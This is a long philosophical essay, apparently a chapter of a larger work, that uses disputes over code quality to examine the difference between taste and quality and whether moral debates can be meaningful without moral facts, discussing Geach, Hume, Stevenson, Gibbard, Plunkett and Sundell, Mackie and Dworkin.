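To argue about quality, people need a standard to judge by. Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, suggests that the standard usually comes from the noun that "good" describes. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining separate observations that it is good and that it is a car, because a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing. "Big" works similarly, since a big flea is not a big animal.

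Different qualities make a knife good and a stomach good, but Geach denies that this makes "good" ambiguous or that the word mainly expresses approval. He compares this to squaring a number. Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 trebles it, so we don't always multiply by the same number, but the answer is fixed once we know which number to square. Similarly, once we know what a knife is, what makes one good does not depend on people's tastes. We can also call someone a good burglar without approving of burglary. And a person who doesn't know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity doesn't yet know what a good one would be like.

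The account fits code well. Programmers build programs out of functions, which are named pieces that each do a particular job. Suppose a function has to put a list of customers in alphabetical order. Much of what would make it good follows from that job. It should get the order right, keep every customer on the list and finish in a reasonable time. A version that lost every tenth customer would be worse, even if a programmer liked it. If other people will have to change the function later, it should also be easy to read.

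But the noun often leaves open how to balance these standards. Two cooks may agree that a good kitchen knife is sharp, stays sharp and is easy to sharpen again, and still disagree about how much of one to give up for another. A narrower description helps, since a good function for a program that someone will run once may be a bad function for hospital equipment. When even the narrower description leaves the balance open, the disagreement is a question of priority, as described in the previous section. Geach's account can explain why "good code" means more than "code I like", but it does not guarantee that one version is best.

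Geach admits that getting from "human act" to "good human act" in this way is much harder, although he thinks it can be done. A chess move is a human act, but a good chess move is not necessarily a good human act. People know what chess moves and sorting functions are for, but they disagree about whether human life is for anything.

Some people also use "bad" in a way that no noun seems to explain. They may call a well-made instrument of torture a bad thing to have in the world without meaning that it works badly. Geach would reply that "thing" is too empty a word to supply a standard, and would ask what we are judging the instrument as. His opponents can answer that they understood the remark without knowing that.

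### Hume's judges

Poetry is a harder case than knives because so much depends on what readers feel. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume wanted to keep two beliefs that seem to conflict. One was that beauty exists in the mind of the person who feels it, which suggests that nobody's feeling is more correct than anyone else's. The other was that some judgements are absurd. He thought ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, with Milton was like saying that a molehill is as high as a mountain. He also thought people accept the proverb about not disputing tastes only when the things they are comparing are nearly equal.

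Hume's solution was that some people are better judges, which he illustrated with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that the two men could taste something the others had missed, though not that the wine was good. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove. Programmers can often test a judgment in a similar way. If a reviewer says that a function will fail when the list of customers is empty, a colleague can run it with an empty list.

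This ability to notice small things, which Hume calls delicacy, is one of five qualities of a true judge. The others are practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. Good sense includes keeping in mind what a work is for, such as persuading in a speech or instructing in a history. The standard of taste is what judges with all five qualities jointly decide. Whether a particular person has these qualities is among the "questions of fact, not of sentiment", so people can argue about it with evidence.

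Hume also accepts that tastes can differ without anyone being at fault. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding between these preferences. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict is the standard because it includes such blameless differences, not because the judges all agree. On this reading, the standard could rank Milton above Ogilby without ranking Ovid against Horace. A coding standard could similarly require programs to check outside input but let each team choose between tabs and spaces.

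The best-known objection to Hume is that his account is circular. If good works are the ones that good judges approve of, and we recognise good judges by their approval of good works, we have no way to identify either. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, reviews several replies. Peter Kivy argued that we can recognise three of a good judge's five qualities without first knowing which works are good, the exceptions being practice and comparison. Windsor agrees about good sense and freedom from prejudice, which people also show outside the arts. But he thinks delicacy is still a problem, because in the arts it means responding with the right feeling as well as noticing what is there. The key in Hume's wine cask confirmed what the tasters had noticed, but no physical evidence of that kind could confirm that a feeling was right.

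Windsor's own reply is that Hume has a separate way to identify good works, by seeing what people go on admiring. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, despite great changes in government, religion and language. Critics can study such works to find general rules about what pleases people, then use those rules to work out who has delicate taste. There is no circle, because critics don't have to consult the true judges first.

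This is the best of the replies, but it holds only if people keep admiring a work because of its qualities. Hume thought authority and prejudice could make a bad poet popular only for a while, but schools can keep a book in circulation for centuries. Long survival is even weaker evidence of quality in software, where a company may keep an old program because replacing it would cost too much. But programmers need this evidence less, because they can run the code.

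### Four tests

These accounts suggest four ways to tell a dispute about taste from a dispute about quality. One is to ask whether someone who knows what they like can still be mistaken in calling it good. If Anna knows how her ice cream tastes and enjoys it, she can't be wrong to call it delicious, though she could be wrong about which flavour it is. But a programmer who is pleased with a sorting function can still be wrong about whether it is good.

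Another test is whether a person who accepts a reason against their verdict makes an error by keeping that verdict. People do give reasons about food. MacFarlane imagines someone objecting that Brussels sprouts taste like grass and that their bitterness drowns out other flavours. Someone can agree that sprouts are bitter and enjoy them anyway, but a programmer who agrees that the function loses customers can't reasonably go on calling it a good way to sort them.

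The third test, whether practice improves judgement, requires a way to tell improvement from change. MacFarlane describes a man, Sam, who takes a four-week course on tasting apples. The instructor assures him that his tastes will be completely different by the end, but different tastes are not necessarily better. To show that Sam had improved, the instructor would need something like the key in the cask, such as a blind test of whether Sam could now tell apart varieties that used to taste the same to him.

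Finally, we can ask whether the problem would go away if people's preferences changed. Ben would have nothing left to complain about if he came to like chocolate ice cream. But a program that trusts all outside input would be just as easy to attack even if the team came to like writing programs that way.

| Subject | Can people who know what they like still be mistaken? | Do reasons bear on the verdict? | Does practice improve judgement? | Would a change of liking remove the problem? |
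|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | Not about whether it is delicious, once they know how it tastes | They can draw attention to a flavour but cannot make liking it an error | It may help people tell flavours apart | Yes |
| Wine | Yes about what is in it, no about which good wine is their favourite | Yes when someone claims to have found a fault | Yes for detecting flavours, less clearly for ranking wines | Yes for a preference, but the key would still be in the cask |
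| Code | Yes about whether it does its job | Yes | Yes, especially when programmers see the results of their decisions | Not if the code fails, but yes if someone only dislikes how it looks |
| Cruelty | Apparently, since people can enjoy it and be wrong to approve | Yes, above all the victim's suffering | Disputed | No, because the victim would still suffer |

The rows for wine and code are mixed because a single subject can involve both kinds of dispute, so the tests work better on particular claims than on whole subjects. Their results are less certain where people disagree about what would count as an improvement, as they do with moral judgement.

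### What programmers mean by good taste

When programmers praise a colleague's taste, they usually mean something that passes these tests. In *What is "good taste" in software engineering?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke defines it as the ability to adopt the engineering values that suit the current project. These values include speed, readability, and the ability to keep working when a component fails, and past a certain point, more of one usually means less of another. Good taste is therefore largely skill at deciding which values to prioritize.

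Goedecke's main example is a choice between two ways of going through a list. A programmer can write a loop, which spells out how to step from one item to the next, or use ready-made operations called "map" and "filter". Map does the same thing to every item, and filter keeps only the items that meet some condition. Goedecke thinks map and filter look nicer, and can defend them on the grounds that they prevent a common mistake, in which a loop starts or stops one item too early or too late. But loops are easier to adapt to unusual tasks, such as taking two items at a time, and it is easier to see how fast they will run. Goedecke cares less about these advantages, but thinks it would be arrogant to say that programmers who care more about them are less skilled.

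Goedecke's account of bad taste shows why disputes between engineers are often about more than taste in the ice-cream sense, where each side just cares about different things. Engineers with bad taste insist on whatever worked for them before, whether or not it suits the project. For example, they may build an internal chart that almost never goes down but is too complicated for any junior engineer to understand. The junior engineers will be stuck even if the engineer who built it loves it. Goedecke compares such people to a broken compass, which happens to be right as long as it stays in one place.

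Goedecke recommends judging an engineer's taste by whether their projects succeed, across several different kinds of project. This avoids the circle in Hume's account, because we can usually tell that a project has failed without asking anyone with good taste. But the evidence is rough, since projects also fail for lack of money, and some may succeed despite their design. The test also takes a project's aims for granted, so a record of success doesn't show that the engineer is a good judge of which projects are worth doing.

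A project's needs can rule out many ways of weighing speed against readability and still leave several that are equally reasonable. A small company's website, for example, may work equally well with loops or with map and filter. Goedecke accepts that engineers trying to suit the same project still have to decide on a balance, and that they rely on their own taste to do it. When several choices are equally reasonable, two good engineers can disagree without either being mistaken, and their dispute is partly about quality and partly about taste.

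### Whether expert taste is just fashion

A sceptic could say that experts everywhere present their own likings as standards. Scott Alexander considers this possibility for art in *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*. Taste might be like physics, in which trained people know something about the world that others get wrong. It might instead be like a priesthood's rules of ritual purity, which the priests agree on and feel disgust at seeing broken, but which have no point for outsiders. Alexander is most sympathetic to a third comparison, with a priesthood that gives half-fake justifications for its rules. One example is the American fashion rule against wearing white after Labor Day. White clothes were supposedly hard to keep clean in autumn, so wearing them looked like boasting about one's servants. Alexander doubts that people were ever really so offended.

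He has several reasons for suspicion. Sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 but would have laughed at anyone who built it in 1950. Experts often despise each other's work. Political quarrels among socialists helped decide the principles of modern architecture, and hoaxes and blind tests have often embarrassed people who claimed to have good taste. This is strong evidence that expert taste in art doesn't track something permanent and universal. It is weaker evidence against standards that belong to a particular practice, since those can change when the practice does.

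Another of Alexander's comparisons, with grammar, helps to show why. "He goed" would be more regular than "he went", but it is a mistake in standard English. English could easily have developed differently, but some people still write it better than others. Similarly, a programming team could have chosen a different house style, but a programmer can still follow the one it has skilfully or clumsily.

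Alexander's *Three Model Organisms For Taste* uses flag design as an example. Some enthusiasts insist that flags be very simple and have no writing, so that soldiers can recognise them through smoke and a seamstress can make them out of bedsheets. But recognition in battle is no longer a main use of flags, and anyone can order a complicated one online. Many medieval flags broke these rules anyway, even though armies carried them into battle. People who have learned the rules still feel that a flag with writing on it looks wrong. A programmer's feeling that a line of code looks wrong could likewise persist after the reason for it is gone, so the programmer should check whether the rule behind the feeling is still useful.

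Even so, Alexander dropped the idea of calling one article in the series "Against Taste", because of a project named Infinita. He finds the name manipulative, since it just adds an "a" to an impressive idea. He admires the name of its predecessor, Vitalia, which referred to both the project's work on longevity and its main supporter, Vitalik Buterin. The two names follow the same formula, but he can explain why Vitalia is cleverer. In another essay, Alexander complains that people use the word "taste" for many different things and so avoid thinking hard about any of them. Programmers use it for Goedecke's kind of judgement, for habits that have lost their purpose, and for simple liking. Giving reasons is pointless only when the dispute is about simple liking.

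### Why cruelty is not like ice cream

Strong feelings do not reliably separate taste from quality. Moral realists often start from how obvious it seems that some acts, such as hitting a baby with a hammer, are wrong whatever anyone thinks. But it seems just as obvious that rotten fish is disgusting, and few people would conclude that flies are mistaken to like it. Realists who rely on what seems obvious must explain why the same reasoning does not prove that some foods are objectively tasty.

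The fourth test distinguishes disputes about taste from disputes about quality. There would be nothing wrong with a meal of rotten fish if someone came to like it and could eat it safely, but babies hit with hammers would still be injured even if everyone came to like seeing it. In his essay on taste, Hume similarly thought that readers should accept harmless differences of custom in old poems, such as princesses who carry their own water. But he counted it as a real flaw in a poem if the poet described vicious behaviour without condemning it, even if everyone in the poet's time had felt the same way. His explanation was that people find it very hard to change their moral feelings and, if they are confident in their standard, refuse to try. This may be why we don't treat moral differences as innocent, but it doesn't show that we are right.

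Asking the public would not settle the matter either. Kölbel believes that most people distinguish matters of fact from matters of opinion, and a survey could find out which they consider morality to be. The results would be evidence about what people mean when they call something wrong. But if everyone meant to state a fact, an error theorist could reply that everyone was mistaken because there are no such facts. If everyone thought that morality was a matter of opinion, a realist could reply that they had misunderstood it.

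An anti-realist can also agree that cruelty is not a matter of taste, as a preference for an ice cream flavor is. When we imagine a society that enjoys cruelty, we judge it by the attitudes we have now, so we condemn it. Those attitudes are about what happens to the victims, not whether we would enjoy watching. Realists and anti-realists can therefore both condemn such a society because its victims suffer. They disagree about whether that suffering would still be a reason to condemn the society if nobody cared about it.

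## Can a debate be meaningful if there is no fact of the matter?

An anti-realist who condemns cruelty still has to explain what people are doing when they argue about it, if no fact makes any of them right. According to step 3 of the argument from coding standards, such a debate can be meaningful, and some people can be better at it than others.

People who call a debate meaningful may mean that the parties really disagree, that reasons bear on the issue, or that settling it makes a difference. A debate can have one of these features without the others. Two friends who agree to meet "next Friday" with different days in mind don't disagree, but clearing up the confusion matters to both of them. A couple who want to paint a room different colours do disagree, even if neither has a reason beyond liking the colour. And people can give careful reasons for and against calling a hot dog a sandwich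 when nothing depends on the answer.

### Two disputes and the realist's challenge

Maya and Omar are reviewing a function that finds customers whose subscriptions are about to end, writes each a reminder and sends it. Maya says the function is clean, a word programmers use to praise well-written code, because she can read it from top to bottom without looking anything up. Omar says it isn't, because it does three jobs and should be three functions. They agree about what the code does, that the single function is quicker to read, and that three functions would be quicker to change.

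Clara and David are talking about their friend Leo, who told his dying grandmother that the family still owned her house, though they had sold it to pay for her care. She died peacefully a week later. Clara says the lie was wrong because his grandmother had a right to know. David says it wasn't, because the truth would only have made her last week miserable. They agree about what happened and about how she would have taken the truth.

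For a realist, a debate has no subject if there is no fact of the matter. When two people disagree about the age of the Earth, one affirms something that the other denies, and they can't both be right. If nothing could make Clara or David right, it is unclear what one is affirming and the other denying.

The simplest anti-realist theory, on which "the lie was wrong" just means "I disapprove of the lie", has the same trouble with disagreement as contextualism about "tasty". Clara and David would both be right, with nothing to argue about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes this as a common objection to the theory, since Clara and David clearly seem to disagree. Ayer, who thought that moral statements express feelings, accepted a similar consequence of his view. Plunkett and Sundell point out in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative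 Terms* (2013) that he conceded that "one really never does dispute about questions of value". Later anti-realists have tried to avoid this conclusion.

### Conflicting attitudes

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their attitudes for or against things can't all be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of two people who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other at a quiet one. They may agree on every fact about the restaurants, and each may know what the other wants. Their disagreement ends when they want to go to the same place.

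Most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company arguing over wages have opposed aims, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen. Stevenson thought that the opposed aims made the dispute an ethical one, because it would continue if the two sides agreed only on the figures but end if they came to share the same aims, even with some figures still in doubt. Attitudes also determine which beliefs are relevant, as a textbook summary from Oxford University Press notes. The company's profits matter to the argument because people's support for a raise depends partly on whether the company can afford it.

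Maya wants to keep the function whole and Omar wants to split it. The team can't do both, so they disagree in attitude, and settling the debate affects what they do with the code. Facts can be relevant because they can change people's attitudes. If Omar learns that the company will stop sending reminders next month, he may no longer care how easy the function is to change. Clara and David can't undo the lie, but they still disagree in attitude about how people should treat Leo and what relatives should do in similar cases.

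But if arguing is a way of changing attitudes, it may seem to be mere persuasion. If Clara got David to condemn the lie by flattering him or threatening to end their friendship, it is not obvious how Stevenson could call that a worse argument than a good reason. Stevenson answered part of this objection when he wrote that a disagreement need not be a contest and could be "an interchange of aims", in which each side influences the other and both benefit. He also came to regret writing so much about disputes between people and so little about one person's uncertainty, because it made his theory seem to underrate how willing people are to revise their moral views.

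But two people can influence each other to their mutual satisfaction and still use bad arguments, so an anti-realist needs some way to tell reasons from pressure. Code review suggests one test of a reason, which is whether someone who understands how it changed their mind can still think they were right to change it. If Omar gives in because Maya has worn him down over forty comments, he will see that this explains why he gave in but doesn't support her view. If he gives in because she describes a case he had overlooked, he can understand exactly what changed his mind and still think he was right. Flattery usually fails this test, and threats don't seem to support the conclusion even before the test is applied.

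A realist will point out that a whole community could examine bad reasons and still accept them. The anti-realist can criticise that community, but only by standards of reasoning that he accepts. This is a defect only if realists can do better, and they too have to rely on the standards they accept.

Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution, and Yale apparently refused him tenure in the 1940s because of this conclusion. Even in such a dispute, people may have many reasons to consider before they run out of them.

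### Conflicting plans

People often want incompatible things, and this need not be a mistake. Someone may want to live in the city and also in the country. Plans, however, need to be consistent. A reviewer who intends both to approve a function and to reject it makes much the same mistake as someone with contradictory beliefs.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard builds on this similarity. On his view, to think that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it, and to think that an act is wrong is, roughly, to plan to blame people for it. People can plan for situations they will never face, so David can plan what to do in Leo's place even if his own grandmother is healthy.

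Clara, then, plans to blame people who tell lies like Leo's, and David plans not to. Nobody could carry out both plans, so Clara and David would disagree even if they never spoke. Similarly, Maya plans to approve functions like this one and Omar plans to send them back.

Reasons bear on plans because plans have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Omar approved a function last week that also did three jobs. Maya can ask him what the difference is, and if he can't find one, he has to give up one of his verdicts. Clara may be in the same position if she once told a dying friend that his son was on the way when he wasn't. This partly answers the charge of mere persuasion, because an inconsistency in Omar's plans is a fault by his own standards, whether or not Maya makes him feel it. But consistency is a weak requirement, since a person could consistently plan to blame everyone who tells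 the dying the truth.

### The Frege–Geach problem

Stevenson and Gibbard both hold that someone who calls the lie wrong expresses an attitude or a plan and does not describe a fact. This view is called expressivism. The best-known objection to it was raised by Geach, whose account of "good" was discussed in the previous section, and independently by the philosopher John Searle. It is called the Frege-Geach problem because Geach drew on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the act of asserting it.

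The objection is about sentences in which the speaker uses a moral word without expressing the attitude. Geach's example, which Meacham (2023) quotes, was about tormenting a cat and getting your little brother to do it. Suppose Leo also asked his brother to repeat the lie. Clara can then argue as follows.

1. Telling the lie was wrong.
2. If telling the lie was wrong, getting Leo's brother to tell it was wrong.
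3. So getting Leo's brother to tell it was wrong.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. But suppose that the meaning of "wrong" is the disapproval it expresses. Clara expresses disapproval of the lie when she asserts line 1. She doesn't express it by asserting line 2, which David could accept as well, since he may think that the lie and the request were equally harmless. So the word would have one meaning in line 1 and another in the first half of line 2, and the argument would be no better than this one, adapted from Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*:

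1. Barclays is a bank.
2. If something is a bank, it is the side of a river.
3. So Barclays is the side of a river.

The problem also arises in sentences without "if". Schroeder (2008) explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that "wrong" fits into every kind of sentence that "green" does, with the same results. People can ask whether something is wrong, deny it, wonder about it or hope that it isn't. Expressivists have to explain how the two words can behave so similarly if they have different kinds of meaning.

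R. M. Hare, an earlier philosopher in the same tradition, replied that everyone faces a version of this task. "The grass is not green" is true in different circumstances from "the grass is green", but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning, because "not" accounts for the difference. Expressivists can hope to say the same about "wrong", but they then have to explain how "not", "if" and similar words affect an attitude.

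On Simon Blackburn's early account of "if", line 2 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of the lie without disapproving of getting Leo's brother to tell it. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 has the combination they disapprove of.

Mark van Roojen showed that this explanation also counts some invalid arguments as valid. Line 2 could be replaced with "It is wrong to disapprove of the lie and not disapprove of getting Leo's brother to tell it." On Blackburn's account this expresses the same attitude as the original line, so the new argument should be valid too. But it isn't, because people who accept its premises and not its conclusion don't contradict themselves. They only fail to live up to their own standards, like someone who thinks murder is wrong and commits murder anyway.

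Gibbard's approach handles the argument better. He represents a judgement by the possibilities it leaves open. Each possibility combines a set of facts with a complete plan for what to do. Only two parts of the plan matter here, which gives four possibilities.

| Blame Leo for telling the lie? | Blame Leo for getting his brother to tell it? | After line 1 | After lines 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
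| Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Yes | No | Open | Ruled out |
| No | Yes | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No | No | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In the only plan left, people blame Leo for both, which is the claim in line 3. The method also works for sentences that mix facts with plans, such as "either the lie was wrong or his grandmother already knew", because every possibility includes both facts and a plan.

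The possibilities in the table still have to correspond to states of mind, and the word "not" makes this difficult. David thinks that the lie was not wrong. This is different from having no view, or from thinking that it would have been wrong not to lie. But if thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, the "not" can go in only two places: a person can fail to disapprove of lying, or can disapprove of not lying. Neither is David's view.

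Many expressivists say that David has a different attitude, such as tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that they assume this conflict without explaining it. Two beliefs conflict because their contents contradict each other, but tolerance and disapproval have the same content, the lie. He adds that expressivists will need more and more of these attitudes as sentences get more complicated. Planning to blame provides the missing place for "not", because David can plan not to blame Leo. But according to Woods, Gibbard's more basic judgement that something is the thing to do still has the problem, because it doesn't involve blame.

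Woods thinks none of these objections is conclusive, partly because we already know of attitudes that conflict in this way, such as approving and disapproving of the same act. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder start from a basic conflict between assent and dissent, and argue that this explains at least as much as theories that assume a single basic attitude. In hybrid theories, moral statements express both a belief and an attitude, and the belief accounts for their logical relations. This avoids most of the difficulty, but such theories become less expressivist the more they rely on belief.

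Step 3 can still hold even if expressivism fails, because there are other ways to explain how people debate without a fact of the matter. The word "clean" works just like "wrong" in these arguments. Maya and Omar can both accept that if the function is clean, the team should release it today. If no fact settles whether the function is clean, then people can reason validly with a word even when no fact settles whether it applies, whatever explains this. A realist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to find something for "clean" to describe, which may be difficult because there are too many candidates.

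### Arguing over how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell think philosophers have been too quick to assume that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Suppose one person says a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies that it has two. On a common theory of number words, the first person has literally said that it has at least one, which is true. The two still disagree, because the first has conveyed that it has exactly one.

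People can disagree in a similar way about words. In what Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation, people argue over how to use a word by using it. One of their examples is a radio debate over whether a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century should include the racehorse Secretariat. Everyone knew which races the horse had won. One side applied "athlete" to animals and the other only to people, so each said something true in its own sense of the word. Each was also urging the other to adopt that sense. In another example, two cooks taste the same chili and argue over whether it is spicy. They care because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice.

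"Clean" may work like "spicy". Maya applies it to code she can read from top to bottom, and Omar applies it to code in which each function does one job. Each is right about the function by their own standard. But if their team accepts only clean code, the choice of standard decides whether it accepts this function and many later ones. So they have something real to disagree about, and each can give reasons for using the word one way rather than the other.

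Plunkett and Sundell apply the same analysis to lying. They imagine Bob, from a planet where "morally right" means something like "producing the most happiness overall". Chris comes from another planet, where it means something like "in accord with the categorical imperative", Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Bob says that lying to make people happy is often morally right, and Chris says that it never is. Each may be correct in his own language. They still disagree, because people on both planets use the phrase to decide how to live and what to hold each other responsible for, and Bob and Chris favor different concepts for those purposes.

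Clara would probably protest that she is talking about what Leo did, not about the word "wrong". *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2021) accepts that many speakers would strongly resist the idea that their debate is about language. One of its replies is that people are often mistaken about how their own language works. Another is that the topic of a dispute can differ from the reason for having it. For example, a couple may argue over whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) adds that a single exchange can express several disagreements, and the one about the word need not be the most important. *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* says that speakers often care more about the others, and are right to.

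These replies are weaker against an objection about how Clara and David understand each other. Clara takes David to be denying exactly what she asserts. If they mean different things by "wrong", each misunderstands the other whenever the other uses the word, even though they speak the same language and would normally notice a misunderstanding. If Omar learned that by "clean" Maya only meant "readable from top to bottom", he might say, "Oh, in that sense it's clean." Clara is much less likely to say that the lie wasn't wrong in David's sense.

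The philosopher David Chalmers recommends finding out what a dispute is about by banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Two people may argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there. If one has to say "vibrations in the air" and the other "something heard", they may find that they agree. Maya and Omar can stop using "clean" and still disagree about whether to split the function, so their dispute isn't merely verbal. Clara and David can likewise stop using "wrong" and still disagree about whether Leo should have told the truth. If they also stop using "should", they may have no words left to state their disagreement, yet it seems to remain. Chalmers calls a concept "bedrock" when nobody can restate a dispute about it in more basic terms. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that basic evaluative words such as "good" are perhaps the most resistant to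 their analysis, so their analysis fits "clean" better than "wrong".

Other critics want to limit the analysis further. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that metalinguistic negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell assume. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. But Plunkett and Sundell only need the analysis to be plausible to show that real disagreement doesn't prove shared meaning. They also leave open whether there is a fact about how people ought to use a word. A realist could accept that Clara and David are negotiating over how to use "wrong" and say that one of them is proposing the correct use.

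### Answers that come from a procedure

Constructivists believe in moral truth but explain it differently from realists. They hold that an answer to a moral question is correct because it follows from a suitable standpoint or procedure. The best-known example is John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or social position, and so couldn't favour themselves.

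A software team could similarly ask which rule about long functions its members would accept if they didn't know whether they would be writing the code, reading it once, or changing it for the next five years. Omar may then realise that he was thinking only of the people who change it. Clara and David could ask which rule about comforting lies they would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the person dying or the relative at the bedside.

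Constructivism can easily explain disagreement, because people can have contradictory beliefs about what follows from a procedure. It also avoids the Frege–Geach problem, since "wrong" describes what the procedure would forbid. But constructivism makes the debate meaningful by giving it correct answers, so it supports step 3 only indirectly. What follows from the team's procedure is correct whatever Maya and Omar think, just as Google's C++ guide forbids exceptions whatever an engineer thinks.

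The difficulty is explaining what makes a procedure suitable. If it is suitable because it respects a moral truth, such as the truth that everyone's interests matter equally, a realist can say that this truth makes the procedure's answers correct. If another procedure selects it, we have to explain what makes that procedure suitable. And if it is suitable because people are committed to it, people with other commitments may get different answers.

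People who accept the same procedure may still reach different results. Clara may say she would want the truth on her deathbed, while David says he wouldn't. They might then agree that relatives should find out what the dying person wants. This would be progress, but they still wouldn't know what to do when someone is too ill to say.

### Structure without a single answer

Lukas Gloor, who defends anti-realism, thinks we should expect results like this. He argues that a subject such as morality can have a structure, which people can describe correctly or incorrectly, without having only one correct interpretation. He compares it to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Someone who sees the duck would be mistaken to say that its beak is completely closed, but there is no point in asking which animal the drawing really shows.

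Gloor came to think this partly through animal advocacy. He had always seen morality as making the world better for every being that counts, while other people saw it as a set of rules they could agree on in order to live together. People who share Gloor's view may find it obvious that they shouldn't buy meat from factory farms, while those who hold the other view may see no duties to animals at all. Gloor used to believe that one side had to be missing the point of morality. He now thinks the two sides may be answering different questions, and that claims can be true or false once somebody specifies the question.

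If Maya's team decides that code is clean when each function does one job, she is wrong to call this function clean, however much she likes it. Similarly, David is probably right about what caused the least suffering, and Clara is probably right about whether Leo respected his grandmother's right to know about her own affairs. Judging still takes competence, since a good judge can see what follows from each standard and notice when two people are using different ones.

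The drawing is a weaker comparison when people must decide what to do next, because nobody has to choose between the duck and the rabbit. Maya and Omar have to keep the function or split it, and Clara has to decide whether to go on blaming Leo. Gloor accepts that people care which standard they use, and he denies that anti-realism means "anything goes". But if all standards are equally good, it is hard to see what reasons people could give for choosing one. An anti-realist can reply that the standards are not equally good for any particular person. Clara has other commitments, and one way of thinking about lies may fit them better than another. That would give her reasons to choose it, although David's commitments may give him different reasons.

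### A debate that always misses

An error theorist can accept that people could debate in all these ways but deny that they do so when they argue about morality. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, rejected objective values partly because of the extent of moral disagreement. He also thought such values would be unlike anything else we know of, because they would have to exist independently of us and still determine what we ought to do. If Mackie is right, Clara is trying to state a moral fact about Leo's lie, but there is no such fact. She isn't expressing a plan or recommending a use of the word "wrong".

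A debate can seem to have everything that makes a debate meaningful and still rest on a mistake, as the witch trials of early modern Europe show. People really disagreed about whether particular neighbours were witches, they examined witnesses, and the result could decide whether someone lived or died. But nobody had the powers in question, so every accusation was false. The testimony only seemed relevant, and most of those taking part could not tell that it wasn't.

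So a defender of step 3 has to consider what would happen if the participants gave up their assumption. If Maya and Omar became convinced that no balance between quick reading and quick changes is objectively correct, they would probably go on arguing, because the team would still have to choose. A witchfinder who became convinced that there were no witches would have nothing left to investigate. Moral debate could be like either of these. Clara might decide that she had no grounds for blaming Leo, or she might still mind the lie as much as before.

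After rejecting objective values, Mackie went on to discuss what sort of morality people should have. He treated morality as a device for living together despite people's limited sympathy for one another. An error theorist can therefore think that moral debate contains a mistake and that a corrected version would be worth having.

### Whether the denial is itself a moral claim

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that nobody can deny moral facts from outside morality, because the denial is itself a moral position. Suppose someone tells Clara that there is no fact about whether the lie was wrong. If this means that the lie wasn't wrong, the speaker has taken David's side and should defend it with moral reasons. If it means that neither verdict is correct, Dworkin would call this a third verdict, which needs as much support as the other two. We can't adopt it just because neither side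 convinces us, since we may only have reason to be uncertain.

The Linux developer who called the choice between comment layouts "completely irrelevant" was also taking a side in the dispute, because the choice mattered if Molnar was right that mixed layouts distract reviewers.

Error theorists reply that they reject an assumption of the debate rather than take a side in it. An atheist who denies that God forbids lying isn't saying that God allows it. Similarly, Mackie can deny that the lie was wrong without calling it permissible, because he thinks there are no objective permissions either. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help Clara decide whether to keep blaming Leo.

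Some expressivists agree with much of what Dworkin says. When Clara says the lie would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it, Blackburn takes her to be expressing another attitude, a refusal to let people's approval excuse the lie. On this view, "it is a fact that the lie was wrong" adds little to "the lie was wrong", and people have to argue for both in the same way. It is then hard to say what Dworkin accepts that these expressivists deny.

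Dworkin's argument does succeed against one common use of anti-realism. If there are no moral facts, it doesn't follow that Clara ought to stop blaming Leo, because there is then no moral fact that she ought to stop.

### How much the coding debates prove

Coding debates show that a debate can be meaningful without a single correct answer. Maya and Omar agree on the relevant facts, and it may be reasonable either to keep the function or to split it. They still disagree about what to do, they have reasons, and their colleagues will have to work with the result. One of them may also be better at the debate, for instance by noticing a conflict with last week's decision or by thinking of a version that is quick both to read and to change. Programmers often improve a function without believing that it has a best version.

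A realist can ask what makes the new version an improvement. Usually it serves the team's ends better, and that is a fact. If no version served anyone's ends better than any other, Maya and Omar would have very little to discuss. So the coding examples support step 3 well if it claims only that a debate can be meaningful without a uniquely correct answer. They don't establish the stronger claim that a debate can be meaningful without any correct answers.

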